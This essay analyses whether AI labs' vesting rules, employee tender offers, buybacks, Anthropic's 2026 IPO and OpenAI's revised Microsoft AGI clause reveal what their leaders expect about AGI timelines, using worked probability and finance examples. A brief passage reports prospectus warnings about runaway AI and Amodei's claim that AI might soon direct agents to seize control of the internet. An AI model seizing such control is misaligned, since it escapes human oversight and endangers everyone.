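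OpenAI shortened its cliff, the wait before employees' first shares vest, from twelve months to six in April 2025, and told staff in December that it was dropping the cliff altogether. Elon Musk's xAI had made a similar change that summer, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). The headline is misleading, because OpenAI's employees still earn their shares gradually, starting on their first day. Walker's title is also slightly out of date, since OpenAI had ended the one-year cliff eight months earlier. Bloomberg and Fortune both relied on a single Wall Street Journal report, which cited unnamed people familiar with the matter, so their agreement adds little evidence.

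Fidji Simo reportedly told staff that the change would encourage new employees to take risks, a reason unrelated to AGI. Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, quotes the Journal's explanation that they could take risks "without fear of being let go" before they received any shares. Nusca and Walker both saw the change as a way to compete for staff. The timing supports their view, because OpenAI and xAI recruit from the same small group of engineers and loosened their terms within months of each other.

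Short timelines might still explain faster vesting, because employees who expected AGI to upset everything within a few years might refuse to wait for their shares. A simple calculation shows how much they would stand to lose by waiting.

### What a long schedule costs someone who expects AGI

Suppose a grant vests in four equal parts, one at the end of each year, and each year there is a 30% chance that AGI arrives and makes the unvested shares worthless. The employee has a 70% chance of receiving the first part. She receives the second only if AGI does not arrive in the first two years, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, and so on. The table compares this with a yearly chance of 5%.

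| End of year | Part of the grant that vests | Chance of receiving it at 30% a year | Chance of receiving it at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 70% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 49% | 90% |
| 3 | 25% | 34% | 86% |
| 4 | 25% | 24% | 81% |
| Expected share of the whole grant | | 44% | 88% |

At a 30% chance per year, AGI is about as likely as not to arrive within two years, which is close to what Altman and Amodei have forecast. At 5% per year, the odds don't reach even for more than thirteen years. So an employee with short timelines would value the grant at half what a colleague with long timelines would, and she should push for cash or faster vesting.

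Dropping the cliff would not help her much. If the shares vest monthly over four years and the yearly chance of AGI is 30%, she can expect to receive 49.3% of the grant with a one-year cliff, 51.7% with a six-month cliff and 52.5% with none. OpenAI's December 2025 change adds less than one percentage point to what she can expect. If the company had instead cut the schedule from four years to two, she could have expected 70%. An employer that wanted to reassure people about AGI would shorten the schedule, not just remove the cliff.

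A one-year cliff matters a great deal to someone who fears losing her job in the first year. If she leaves after eleven months, she loses all the shares she would otherwise have earned, which are 11/48 of the grant, or 23%. That fits the reason OpenAI gave.

A company planning to replace its recruits with AI within a year would have a motive to keep the vesting cliff, because it could then let them go without giving them any shares. OpenAI dropped its cliff, which is slight evidence that it didn't expect to replace new staff so soon. But it may have dropped the cliff because it thought it would otherwise lose too many recruits to rivals. Competition for staff explains the change well enough that the likelihood ratio is probably close to 1.

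### Who bears the risk

Paying employees in shares that vest over four years does not show that a company's leader has long timelines for AGI. The 44% in the table is a problem for the employee, not for the people who run the company. A leader who privately thought that AGI would make unvested shares worthless should be happy to pay with them. If a recruit thinks her grant is worth $1 million and he thinks she will probably receive less than half of it, he is getting her work at a discount. That would be a reason to question his honesty with his staff.

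Companies also tend to copy the usual four-year vesting schedule without much thought, so a start-up that has never considered AGI would probably offer the same schedule as one preoccupied with it. An observer could learn more from a much longer one, because someone would have had to choose it.

AGI may not make the companies' shares worthless. That could happen if a rival built AGI first, or if a government took over the technology, a risk that Anthropic mentions in its prospectus. But the companies' investors are mostly betting that whoever builds AGI will become enormously valuable.

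### If AGI makes the shares more valuable

Suppose now that AGI would multiply the shares' value by ten, and that the chance of it arriving each year is still 30%. An employee with a $1 million grant is thinking of leaving after one year, and AGI has not arrived. If she leaves, she gives up three quarters of her grant, worth $750,000 at today's price.

The value she places on those shares depends on what she expects AGI to do to their price. If she expects it to make them worthless, she should value them at about $383,000, found by multiplying today's price of each unvested quarter by its chance of vesting before AGI and adding the results. If she expects AGI to multiply their price by ten, the next quarter to vest is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10, or 3.7 times today's price. The two after that are worth more because AGI will have had longer to arrive, and all three together are worth about $4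 million. The vesting schedule therefore gives her a strong reason to stay if she expects AGI to raise the price this much, but little reason if she expects it to make the shares worthless.

A small chance of a large gain is enough to offset the risk. If AGI had a 90% chance of making the shares worthless and a 10% chance of multiplying their value by ten, their expected value would be unchanged. Today's price already includes whatever gain investors expect, so for the $4 million to be right she has to be more optimistic than they are, as many people who join an AI company probably are.

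An employee loses her unvested shares if she loses her job. If AGI makes the company ten times as valuable and also does her work, the company could let her go and keep those shares. If she expects this, she would want her shares to vest quickly because she expects their value to soar. Once they vest, she keeps them even if she loses her job, and she can decide separately whether to sell them.

Keeping staff may be the best reason for a leader who expects AGI to choose a long vesting schedule. He might think AGI will arrive in two years and that losing his best researchers to a rival just beforehand would be a disaster. If their grants vested over two years, they would have no unvested shares to lose by leaving then, whereas under a four-year schedule half of each grant would still be unvested.

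## Employees selling their shares

Employees can sell their vested shares if their company allows it, and hundreds of people at OpenAI and Anthropic have done so. Their choices are clearer evidence of what they believe than most company actions are, because they were deciding what to do with their own money. Employees who expected their company to build AGI within a few years and profit hugely from it would seem to have a strong reason to keep their shares.

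### Three large sales

OpenAI's shares do not trade on a stock exchange, and Anthropic's did not until November 2026. Employees of private companies usually sell in a tender offer, in which a buyer sets a price and eligible holders decide how many shares to sell. Stripe, Databricks and SpaceX arranged such sales for their staff while putting off going public.

Early employees and investors at OpenAI and Anthropic had sold an estimated $14 billion of shares in five years, according to a June report by The Information summarized in *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026). OpenAI had held at least eight sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic, a younger company, held its first in May 2025. Three recent sales were especially large.

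| Sale | Valuation | Buyer | Sold | Limit or demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | Outside investors | $6.6 billion | OpenAI allowed up to $10.3 billion |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | $350 billion | Outside investors | Less than buyers wanted | Buyers wanted $5–6 billion |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | OpenAI itself | About $7 billion | Not disclosed |

The buyers of OpenAI employees' shares in October 2025 included Thrive Capital, SoftBank and T. Rowe Price, according to Ghaffary's *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (2025). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic's sale used the valuation it was then discussing with new investors. In August 2026 OpenAI bought the shares itself, with no outside buyers, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out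 $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*.

### Who could sell, and how much

OpenAI's employees have to hold their shares for two years before selling. According to Moneywise's *600 OpenAI employees scored $6.6 billion in a single day*, this rule had kept the many people who joined after ChatGPT's release in late 2022 from selling earlier, and the October 2025 sale was the first real chance for many of them. An engineer hired in 2024 could not have sold that October, whatever she believed about AGI.

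OpenAI also caps how much each person can sell. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* that the cap was $10 million in late 2024, and that former employees could count on selling only $2 million if too many people wanted to sell. By October 2025 OpenAI had raised the cap to $30 million. Moneywise and The Decoder give different reasons for the increase, although both rely on the same Wall Street Journal article. Moneywise writes that the old cap had frustrated top researchers and engineers who could have sold more. The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires* attributes the change to a request from investors. If Moneywise is right, some of OpenAI's most valuable staff were keen to sell, whereas The Decoder's account shows only that there was demand from investors.

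More than 600 people sold shares in October 2025, and about 75 of them reached the cap. Those 75 sold $2.25 billion between them, a third of the total. The others sold about $8 million each on average. It isn't public how many of the others had no more shares to sell and how many chose to keep the rest. It also isn't known how much more the 75 would have sold without a cap.

The sales reveal very little about the leaders whose forecasts critics doubt. Altman has said that he owns no shares in OpenAI. Brockman testified in court that his stake was worth about $30 billion, so the maximum sale allowed in October 2025 would have been roughly a thousandth of it. The sales might instead reveal what researchers, engineers and other staff believe. Some work on unreleased models, so their views could be a useful guide to when AGI will arrive, but many others have no special knowledge of this.

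### Opposite readings of the same sale

A critic can argue that the company that builds AGI will be worth many times what OpenAI is worth today, so an employee who expected OpenAI to build it soon would not sell shares at a $500 billion valuation. Hundreds of employees did sell, and the critic concludes that people who know the technology well do not expect AGI soon, whatever their leaders tell the public.

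OpenAI allowed employees to sell $10.3 billion in shares, but they left about a third of that unsold. Someone familiar with the deal told Ghaffary that this could mean staff were confident in the business's long-term prospects.

OpenAI originally aimed for a $6 billion sale and later raised the limit, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI completes $6.6B share sale at $500B valuation* (2025). Employees therefore sold about a third less than the $10.3 billion limit but 10% more than the original goal. If OpenAI set the new limit generously in case of high demand, the unsold portion is not evidence that employees chose to keep shares they could have sold.

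Anthropic's sale is better evidence that staff wanted to keep their shares. When the company launched it in February 2026, the expected size was $5 billion to $6 billion (Gülen, 2026, *Anthropic offers staff $6B share sale at staggering $350B valuation*). Employees sold less than that. According to *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese news report, The Information suggested that some of them expected a better price after the company went public. That is a belief about share prices over the next year, and someone who thinks AGI is thirty years away could easily hold it.

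Both readings treat an opinion about a company's shares as an opinion about AGI, but the two can differ completely. Goldman pointed out that Dario Amodei and two other former OpenAI employees who had helped to found Anthropic seemed eligible to use the 2024 sale to sell any OpenAI shares they owned. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its staff were taking part. If Amodei did sell, it would not have been a sign that he doubted AGI, because he might have expected Anthropic to get there first.

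### What sellers gave up

So far, people who sold early would usually have made more by waiting. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation includes the $122 billion it raised from new investors in March 2026. A fair comparison has to leave out that money and count only the shares that already existed, which were worth $730 billion. In August, OpenAI bought shares from employees at the same $852 billion valuation.

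The table shows what $1 million of shares would have been worth if the seller had kept them until the later date. Victor and Woo's *OpenAI Wraps Up Tender as AI Talent War Heats Up* puts the valuation in OpenAI's 2023 sale at roughly $27 billion, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Deal Lets Employees Sell Shares at $86 Billion Valuation* (2024) gives the valuation in the next sale. The Anthropic rows use prices per share from Forge's *Anthropic IPO* and assume that employees received the price of the latest funding round.

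| Sale | Valuation or price at the sale | Later valuation or price | Later value of $1 million sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | $27 billion | $730 billion, August 2026 | Up to $27 million |
| OpenAI, February 2024 | $86 billion | $730 billion, August 2026 | Up to $8.5 million |
| OpenAI, late 2024 | $157 billion | $730 billion, August 2026 | Up to $4.6 million |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | $730 billion, August 2026 | Up to $1.46 million |
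| Anthropic, May 2025 | $56.09 a share | $589.01 a share, May 2026 | $10.5 million |
| Anthropic, spring 2026 | $259.14 a share | $589.01 a share, May 2026 | $2.3 million |

The OpenAI figures are upper limits because the company issued new shares between these dates, so each share represented a smaller part of the company. Anthropic's public share sale in November was at $83 a share, but that price is not comparable with the earlier ones because the number of shares had changed.

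An employee who sold $30 million of OpenAI shares in October 2025 had missed a further gain of up to $13.8 million by the following August. Some colleagues had sold for less that summer, when SoftBank bought $1 billion of shares from OpenAI employees at a $300 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025). The October price was about two-thirds higher, but talks on the SoftBank deal had begun before anyone discussed the October sale.

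The people who sold in August 2026 may have given up nothing, given OpenAI's trouble raising money that autumn.

None of this shows what the sellers expected. Prices rose partly because events went better than either buyers or sellers had expected, and an employee who sold before a rise may have been as optimistic as the investor who bought her shares.

The two companies' shares also rose at very different rates. Anthropic's price more than quadrupled between September 2025 and May 2026, from $140.97 to $589.01, while OpenAI's rose by less than half between October 2025 and August 2026. An OpenAI employee who expected rapid progress in AI in autumn 2025 was right, but much of the gain went to people who owned shares in a competitor. Even if she was sure about the technology, she had good reason not to leave all her money in one company.

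### Why an optimist might sell half

The standard reply to the critic is that employees sell to diversify their wealth across several investments. People at AI companies have unusually good reason to do so. At the price of Anthropic's public share sale, its employees' stock options and stock units averaged $43.9 million per employee, before subtracting what they must pay to exercise their options, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Few of them can have nearly that much in other savings, and their salaries depend on the same company.

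Suppose an employee's whole wealth is $10 million in her company's shares. She thinks the shares are equally likely to rise to five times their current value or fall to a fifth of it. Their expected value is then 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 2.6 times today's value. If she cared only about expected value, she would keep every share.

But an extra million dollars matters less to her the richer she is. Economists often represent this with logarithmic utility, which means that every doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction. Going from $2 million to $4 million is then worth as much to her as going from $20 million to $40 million.

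If she keeps a fraction *f* of her shares and holds the rest as cash, her wealth will be 1 + 4*f* times today's if the price rises and 1 − 0.8*f* times today's if it falls. She chooses *f* to make this as large as possible:

0.5 × ln(1 + 4*f*) + 0.5 × ln(1 − 0.8*f*)

At the best choice, keeping slightly more would add as much satisfaction in the good case as it took away in the bad one:

4 ÷ (1 + 4*f*) = 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8*f*)

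The solution is *f* = 0.5, so she sells half.

| Part she sells | Wealth if the price rises | Wealth if it falls | Average | Certain sum she would value equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50 million | $2 million | $26 million | $10 million |
| A quarter | $40 million | $4 million | $22 million | $12.6 million |
| Half | $30 million | $6 million | $18 million | $13.4 million |
| Three quarters | $20 million | $8 million | $14 million | $12.6 million |
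| All | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |

Keeping all her shares would give her the highest average outcome, but she would be no more satisfied than if she sold them all, because for her the chance of a fivefold gain exactly offsets the chance of an 80% loss. Selling half lowers her average outcome by $8 million but leaves her better off by her own standards.

This example doesn't depend on when AGI will arrive. She might be certain it will come by 2028 and still see an even chance of losing 80%, because competition might drive the price of AI down to what it costs to run.

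### What the size of a sale reveals

If she thinks the chance of a fivefold rise is *p* instead of one half, then by the same method she should keep a fraction 1.5*p* − 0.25 of her shares. At 60% she sells 35% of them, and at 70% she sells 20%. She keeps everything only if she is at least 83% sure. An observer who sees her sell some shares can therefore conclude only that she is less than 83% sure of a fivefold rise in the share price, and nothing about her views on AGI.

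The proportion of her shares that an employee sold would be more informative than the dollar amount, since it should fall by fifteen percentage points for every ten-point rise in her confidence. But the published figures are for dollars sold, and OpenAI's $30 million cap makes them even less informative. An employee with $100 million in shares and no other wealth would sell the full $30 million at any confidence below about 63%, so outsiders couldn't tell from the sale how far below that her confidence was.

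How much the employee sells also depends on her other savings. If she already had $10 million in cash from an earlier sale, on top of her $10 million in shares, half of her wealth would be outside the company, so she would sell nothing. She could therefore sell in one tender offer and hold in the next without changing her mind.

Employees may also sell for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects. They may want to buy a house, and Wilson notes that some owe tax on their shares before they have had a chance to sell them. Others may think that buyers are paying too much. An employee can expect AGI soon and still be glad to sell to someone who expects even more from it. *'A pressure cooker ready to explode'* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that in May 2026 some people were so eager for Anthropic shares that they were willing to wire hundreds of thousands of dollars to brokers without checking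 that the shares existed.

### Insiders at listed companies

Executives and directors of publicly traded US companies have to report their trades in their company's shares, and economists have tested whether those trades predict returns. *Are Insider Trades Informative?* (Lakonishok and Lee, 2001) used trades from 1975 to 1995 to compare companies whose insiders had bought heavily over six months with companies whose insiders had sold heavily. Over the next twelve months, shares in the first group returned 7.8 percentage points more, or 4.8 points more after adjusting for company size and how cheap the shares were. Insiders' purchases predicted returns, mainly at smaller companies, but their sales did not.

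Jeng, Metrick and Zeckhauser (2003) reached a similar result using a different method in *Estimating the Returns to Insider Trading*. They calculated the returns on one portfolio of all the shares insiders bought and another of all the shares insiders sold, holding each share for six months after the insider's trade. The shares insiders bought beat the expected return on comparable shares by more than 6% a year. The shares they sold did not do significantly better or worse than expected.

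This is probably because people have many reasons to sell shares but few to buy them. An executive whose pay and career already depend on a company is unlikely to put more of her own money into it unless she expects its share price to rise.

These results carry over to OpenAI and Anthropic only in part. The studies covered executives, directors and large shareholders, whereas the sellers in a tender offer include hundreds of ordinary staff. The studies also measured share prices over months, not the arrival of a technology. The law bars insiders at listed companies from trading on important unpublished information, so it may have prevented the sales that would have predicted most. But sales in a tender offer may predict even less, because OpenAI's staff must accept the date the company sets, while an executive can usually choose which month to sell in. The staff therefore have little chance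 to sell just before bad news.

Purchases would be more revealing, but private companies rarely let their employees buy extra shares. The nearest equivalent is when employees ask for more of their pay in shares instead of cash. Keeping shares they could have sold is financially similar, since they are turning down the cash the shares would fetch. But people also keep shares out of habit, or to put off a tax bill.

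### Selling to spend or give before AGI

An employee who expects AGI may prefer to have money before it arrives, although the critic assumes she will want as much as possible afterward. She may not need a fortune if AGI makes most goods very cheap, or be able to use one if it leads to disaster. Suppose AGI would multiply the value of her shares by five but make each dollar a tenth as useful to her. Shares worth $1 million today would then be worth $5 million, but that would do her only as much good as $500,000 does now, so she would do better to sell and spend the money before AGI arrives.

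Money could also matter more after AGI. If AI does nearly all intellectual work, an engineer may no longer be able to earn a salary and could have only her investments to live on. Someone who expects this has a reason to save, and perhaps to keep shares in the companies that would profit. Expecting AGI soon can therefore be a reason to sell shares or to keep them, depending on what an employee thinks the world will be like afterwards.

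Donors who want to fund research on preventing AI disasters have a clearer reason to act early, because the research has to come before the disaster. Such a donor who expects AGI in three years gains nothing from shares that quintuple in year four, so she should sell and give now even if she is sure the price will rise. A sale for this purpose would be evidence that the seller expects AGI soon.

Several OpenAI employees who reached the $30 million cap in October 2025 put their remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to The Currency's *How a job at OpenAI became the greatest lottery ticket*. Money in these funds must go to charity, but the donor can take years to choose which one. The pledges at Anthropic are larger. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that all the company's co-founders had promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and that staff had pledged shares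 worth billions of dollars.

Gifts like these are consistent with a belief that AGI is near, but donors could have other reasons for making them. Donors can deduct a gift to a donor-advised fund from their taxable income in the year they make it, which is especially valuable in a year when they have sold $30 million of shares. The money can then stay in the fund, so the gift does not show that the donor is in a hurry. The timing and purpose of grants from these funds would be better evidence. Quick grants for AI safety research would suggest that donors thought time was short, while leaving the money to grow for decades would suggest that they did not.

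An observer might guess that 70% of eligible employees with long timelines and 60% of those with short timelines would sell some shares in a tender offer. If she initially thought there was a 50% chance that a particular employee had long timelines, learning that he had sold would raise her estimate to about 54%. If she thought many people with short timelines were selling to donate the proceeds, the two percentages might be equal, and she would learn nothing about his timelines from the sale.

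### When the company is the buyer

In August 2026, OpenAI bought $7 billion of its own shares from employees. A buyback leaves each remaining share with a claim on a larger part of the business, so the other owners gain if the price later rises. If AGI made OpenAI's shares five times as valuable, the ones it bought would be worth $35 billion. A critic who counts the employees' sales as evidence against short timelines should therefore count the company's purchase as evidence for them.

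OpenAI had other uses for the $7 billion. It would have covered about eight weeks of the company's cash burn, and it was more than a fifth of what the company planned to spend on training models that year. A leader who thought computing power would decide the race to AGI might have preferred to spend the money on processors.

But he would also have needed to keep his best researchers. Meta had offered some AI researchers pay packages worth up to $300 million, according to Moneywise. O'Brien (2025), in *Sam Altman on AI bubble*, described OpenAI's October 2025 share sale as designed to keep staff. The head of Caplight, a company that tracks private share prices, told The Information that employers come under a lot of pressure once employees have held fully vested shares for a while. Letting employees sell can backfire, because someone with $30 million no longer needs a job. But refusing might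 have driven them to a competitor that offered cash or shares they could sell, and OpenAI would have faced that problem even if its leaders had expected no AGI before 2050.

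## Company deals that give up future gains

In August 2026 OpenAI bought $7 billion of its own shares. Three months later Anthropic sold more than $100 billion of new shares, most of them in its initial public offering. Between October 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI agreed to give up a clause in its contract with Microsoft that would have saved it billions of dollars if it reached AGI early. Through the share sale and the contract change, both companies gave up possible future gains for immediate benefits, which looks odd if their leaders expect those gains to be enormous.

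### What Anthropic sold

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. The initial sale was of 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, up 17%, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). Huamani reported in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) that this gave the company a market value of $1.75 trillion.

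Dividing $1.75 trillion by 1.17 gives Anthropic a value of about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so the $81 billion sale was roughly 5.4% of the company. The $1.75 trillion seems to include shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind its employees' options. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts only the 13.4 billion existing shares, adds 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy, and gets 8.4%.

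Anthropic (2026) announced that it had also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Altogether it issued about 1.42 billion new shares, or 8% of the company on the wider count and 11% on the narrower one. It expected to keep about $117 billion after costs, according to Zinner (2026) in *Anthropic After the IPO*. If powerful AI made the shares ten times as valuable, the new ones would be worth nearly $1.2 trillion, and Anthropic's earlier owners would have given them up for a tenth of that.

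Anthropic's co-founders gave up very little control. Under the terms in the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven of them jointly hold a single special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. A separate trust elects most of the board. The seven companies that bought shares privately received stock with no general voting rights. Someone who expected AI to remake the world might sell claims on future profits while keeping voting control, but founders of ordinary technology companies often do the same when they go public.

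Few existing owners sold in the offering. Those who did sold 23.6 million shares, worth about $2 billion, or 2% of the public sale. From the first day of trading, directors, officers and staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of the shares they had agreed not to trade for a time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). MarketWatch put this first batch at up to 315 million shares. This batch and four later ones bring the total that can be sold by February 2, 2027 to about 1.6 billion shares, and another 1.7 billion can be sold after Anthropic's annual results. The rest become available in stages over the following year.

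Nobody outside the company knows yet how many of these shares their owners have sold. Anthropic's directors and senior executives will have to report their trades, so outsiders will be able to compare Amodei's sales with his forecasts, which they could not do while the company was private.

### What Anthropic told investors about powerful AI

A company that sells shares to the American public must publish a prospectus describing its business and risks, and investors can sue if it misleads them. Anthropic's statements in a prospectus should therefore be more careful than its chief executive's remarks at a conference.

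Anthropic warned in its S-1 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It wrote that its models produce a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research. It also told investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own progress until afterwards (Carpenter, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO statement*). In their letter to investors, the founders called AI "one of the most consequential technologies in human history" and wrote that, if managed well, it could greatly increase economic growth, according to Anthropic's website for the offering.

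None of these passages commits Anthropic to a date, though Amodei had been more specific a month before the filing. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he warned in September that AI able to direct a swarm of agents to seize control of the whole internet might be only six to twelve months away. The equivalent warning in the prospectus is that models might develop too quickly for Anthropic to put adequate safety measures in place. Mowshowitz thought the company was downplaying the danger and trying to sound as much like a normal business as possible.

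Anthropic's lawyers would probably have removed a date whatever Amodei believed, so its absence is weak evidence that he becomes less confident when he can be sued. US law protects companies from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, but that protection does not cover IPOs. If Anthropic had promised a "country of geniuses" by 2027 and been wrong, it would have risked a lawsuit in 2028.

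The frightening passages are also weak evidence that Anthropic expects powerful AI soon. Companies list anything that might hurt shareholders, however unlikely, because they could be sued over a risk they left out. Anthropic's list of risks ran to 93 pages, against 38 for the rocket and AI company SpaceX, which had gone public in June. The extra length shows that Anthropic takes unusual dangers seriously or that its lawyers are thorough, but not when Anthropic expects those dangers.

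### Why a share sale can be bad news

Most people who wrote about contradictions in the IPO meant the one between safety and profit. Huamani, for example, described a company that warns its technology could cause catastrophe and now faces pressure from shareholders to earn more from it. Under the argument from conduct, the contradiction would instead be that a company expecting powerful AI soon is selling shares for far less than they would be worth if it succeeds.

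Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf made a well-known version of this argument in finance in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). They asked what investors should conclude when a company issues shares, assuming that managers know more than investors about the company's value and act for its existing owners. Such managers will be keen to sell overpriced shares and reluctant to sell underpriced ones.

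Suppose a company is worth $3,000 billion if its secret research is going well and $1,000 billion if it is going badly. The managers know which is true, but investors think the two are equally likely. The company needs $100 billion for a project that will be worth $120 billion.

If investors assume that the company would sell shares in either case, they value it, including the project, at $2,120 billion, the average of $3,120 billion and $1,120 billion. Their $100 billion then buys 4.7% of the company. Existing owners keep the other 95.3%, and the first two rows of the table show what that stake is worth.

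| What the managers do | Existing owners' stake if research is going well | Existing owners' stake if research is going badly |
|---|---|---|
| Do not sell shares | $3,000 billion | $1,000 billion |
| Sell shares for a project worth $120 billion | $2,973 billion | $1,067 billion |
| Sell shares for a project worth $200 billion | $3,055 billion | $1,145 billion |

If the research is going well, selling shares costs the existing owners $27 billion because the new investors get their 4.7% too cheaply, so the managers turn the project down even though it is profitable. They go ahead only if the research is going badly. Investors can work this out, so they take a share sale as a sign that the research is going badly and will pay only the lower price.

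In Anthropic's case, the secret would be how close the company is to powerful AI, since its managers can see unreleased models that the public can't. The offer price valued the company at about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors were already paying for rapid growth. If the managers knew that powerful AI was further off than investors hoped, this was a good time to sell.

The conclusion changes if the company badly needs the money. In the last row of the table, the project is worth $200 billion, perhaps because the company would fall behind its rivals without it. Investors' $100 billion now buys 4.5% of the company, and the existing owners come out ahead even if the research is going well. The managers therefore sell the stake regardless of what they know about the research, so investors can't learn anything about it from the sale. With these figures, the conclusion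 changes when each $100 billion raised adds about $47 billion to the company's value beyond the $100 billion itself.

Being close to AGI makes the shares more valuable, but it also makes the money from selling them more useful. Suppose that the first company to reach AGI takes the whole prize, that Anthropic has a 25% chance of being first, and that it sells 8% of itself. The existing owners keep 92%, so they gain from the sale if the money raises the chance above 25 ÷ 0.92, or 27.2%. The size of the prize doesn't change this threshold, because a bigger prize raises the value of the shares sold and of the added chance in the same proportion.

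### How badly Anthropic needed the money

In June 2026, Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, gave the need for money as the reason for going public. She said that training and running models had a very big upfront cost, that companies at the frontier would "need access to capital", and that the public market was well suited to providing it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic President Says Training Costs Drive AI Companies Toward Public Market* (2026).

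Yet Anthropic was not short of cash. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion since its founding, still had $131 billion, and had positive cash flow in the first half of 2026. He explains that the loss of more than $80 billion in the prospectus came from a rise in Anthropic's value, which forced it to revalue notes that investors could exchange for shares. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments fell due in the twelve months after September 30, an amount it could have paid almost twice over without selling any shares.

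In Myers and Majluf's model, managers who think their shares are underpriced should spend the company's cash first, then borrow, and issue shares only as a last resort. Anthropic issued shares while most of its cash was unspent, which is some evidence that its managers did not think the shares were underpriced.

The need looks more real over a longer period. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $900 billion, about half of it due by the end of 2030. If it keeps spending 57% of its revenue on computing and puts its $131 billion toward it too, its revenue would have to average about $130 billion a year to pay the $450 billion or so due by then. That is nearly twice the $68 billion a year implied by its third quarter. The IPO money lowers the required average to a little over $80 billion.

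The IPO therefore insures Anthropic against slower growth. Its revenue rose 45% in the third quarter, so it might well reach $130 billion without help, but it would still owe the money if growth stalled. Collins (2026), in *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history*, quotes a description of the company's investments as ones "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". A company would hardly need this insurance if it were certain of having a country of geniuses by 2027, rather than just thinking it likely.

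Anthropic may also need more computing power than it has ordered, as Mowshowitz expects. It would then need the cash to buy processors before its rivals do, and the argument about staying in the race would apply more directly.

Google, one of the private buyers, paid about $10 billion for Anthropic shares. This seems to contradict the idea that well-informed people thought them overpriced, because Google has its own frontier laboratory and may understand Anthropic's prospects better than almost anyone outside the company. But Google had already promised Anthropic $20 billion of further financing, on certain conditions, and Zinner explains that this purchase used up half of it. The chipmaker AMD's $2.5 billion purchase also counted towards an earlier promise. Five of the seven private buyers sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, so some of their money will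 come back to them as orders.

The people who run Anthropic chose to go public and own many of its shares, so the sale deserves more weight than a decision made by junior staff. But companies also list for other reasons, such as making it easy for employees and early investors to sell. If 90% of companies in Anthropic's position would go public with long timelines and 80% would with short ones, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which would raise an observer's probability that Anthropic has long timelines from 50% to 53%.

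OpenAI has taken longer to go public. When Anthropic filed its first draft in June, the Financial Times described a race to the stock market between Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX. OpenAI confirmed a confidential filing that month, but in late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that its IPO was expected in 2027. In November OpenAI was trying to sell $20 billion of shares privately, at a lower valuation than it had first asked for. This suggests that it needed the money and that investors determined the timing, rather than that its managers were waiting because they thought the shares were underpriced.

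### The AGI clause

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft is closer to a direct bet on AGI than any share sale, because the word AGI was in the contract.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019 in return for the right to use OpenAI's technology. It later became entitled to a share of OpenAI's revenue, which press reports put at 20%. Microsoft's licence and the other commercial terms covered only pre-AGI technology, and OpenAI's non-profit board kept the power to decide when the company had reached AGI. OpenAI presented this as a safeguard to keep the most powerful technology under the control of a body with a duty to humanity, but it also gave OpenAI a way out of an expensive contract.

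Microsoft and OpenAI rewrote their contract in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a more conventional for-profit company. They agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032 and cover models built after AGI. The revenue share would continue until the panel confirmed AGI.

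In April 2026 the companies removed that last link as well. OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 at the same percentage, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap whose size they did not announce.

| Revision | What OpenAI received | What Microsoft received |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Microsoft's agreement to the new company structure; freedom to buy computing elsewhere without giving Microsoft first refusal | A stake of about 27%, worth about $135 billion; a promise to buy $250 billion of its cloud services; access to models after AGI; freedom to pursue AGI on its own |
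| April 2026 | A cap on its payments; freedom to sell its products through any cloud provider; an end to Microsoft's exclusive licence | Payments through 2030 whether or not AGI arrives; an end to its own revenue-share payments to OpenAI |

OpenAI made its larger concession in October. Under the original terms, if OpenAI reached AGI in early 2028, Microsoft would have had no access to the new technology. The revised terms let Microsoft use it for about four more years, which was a great deal to give away for a company that expected AGI by then.

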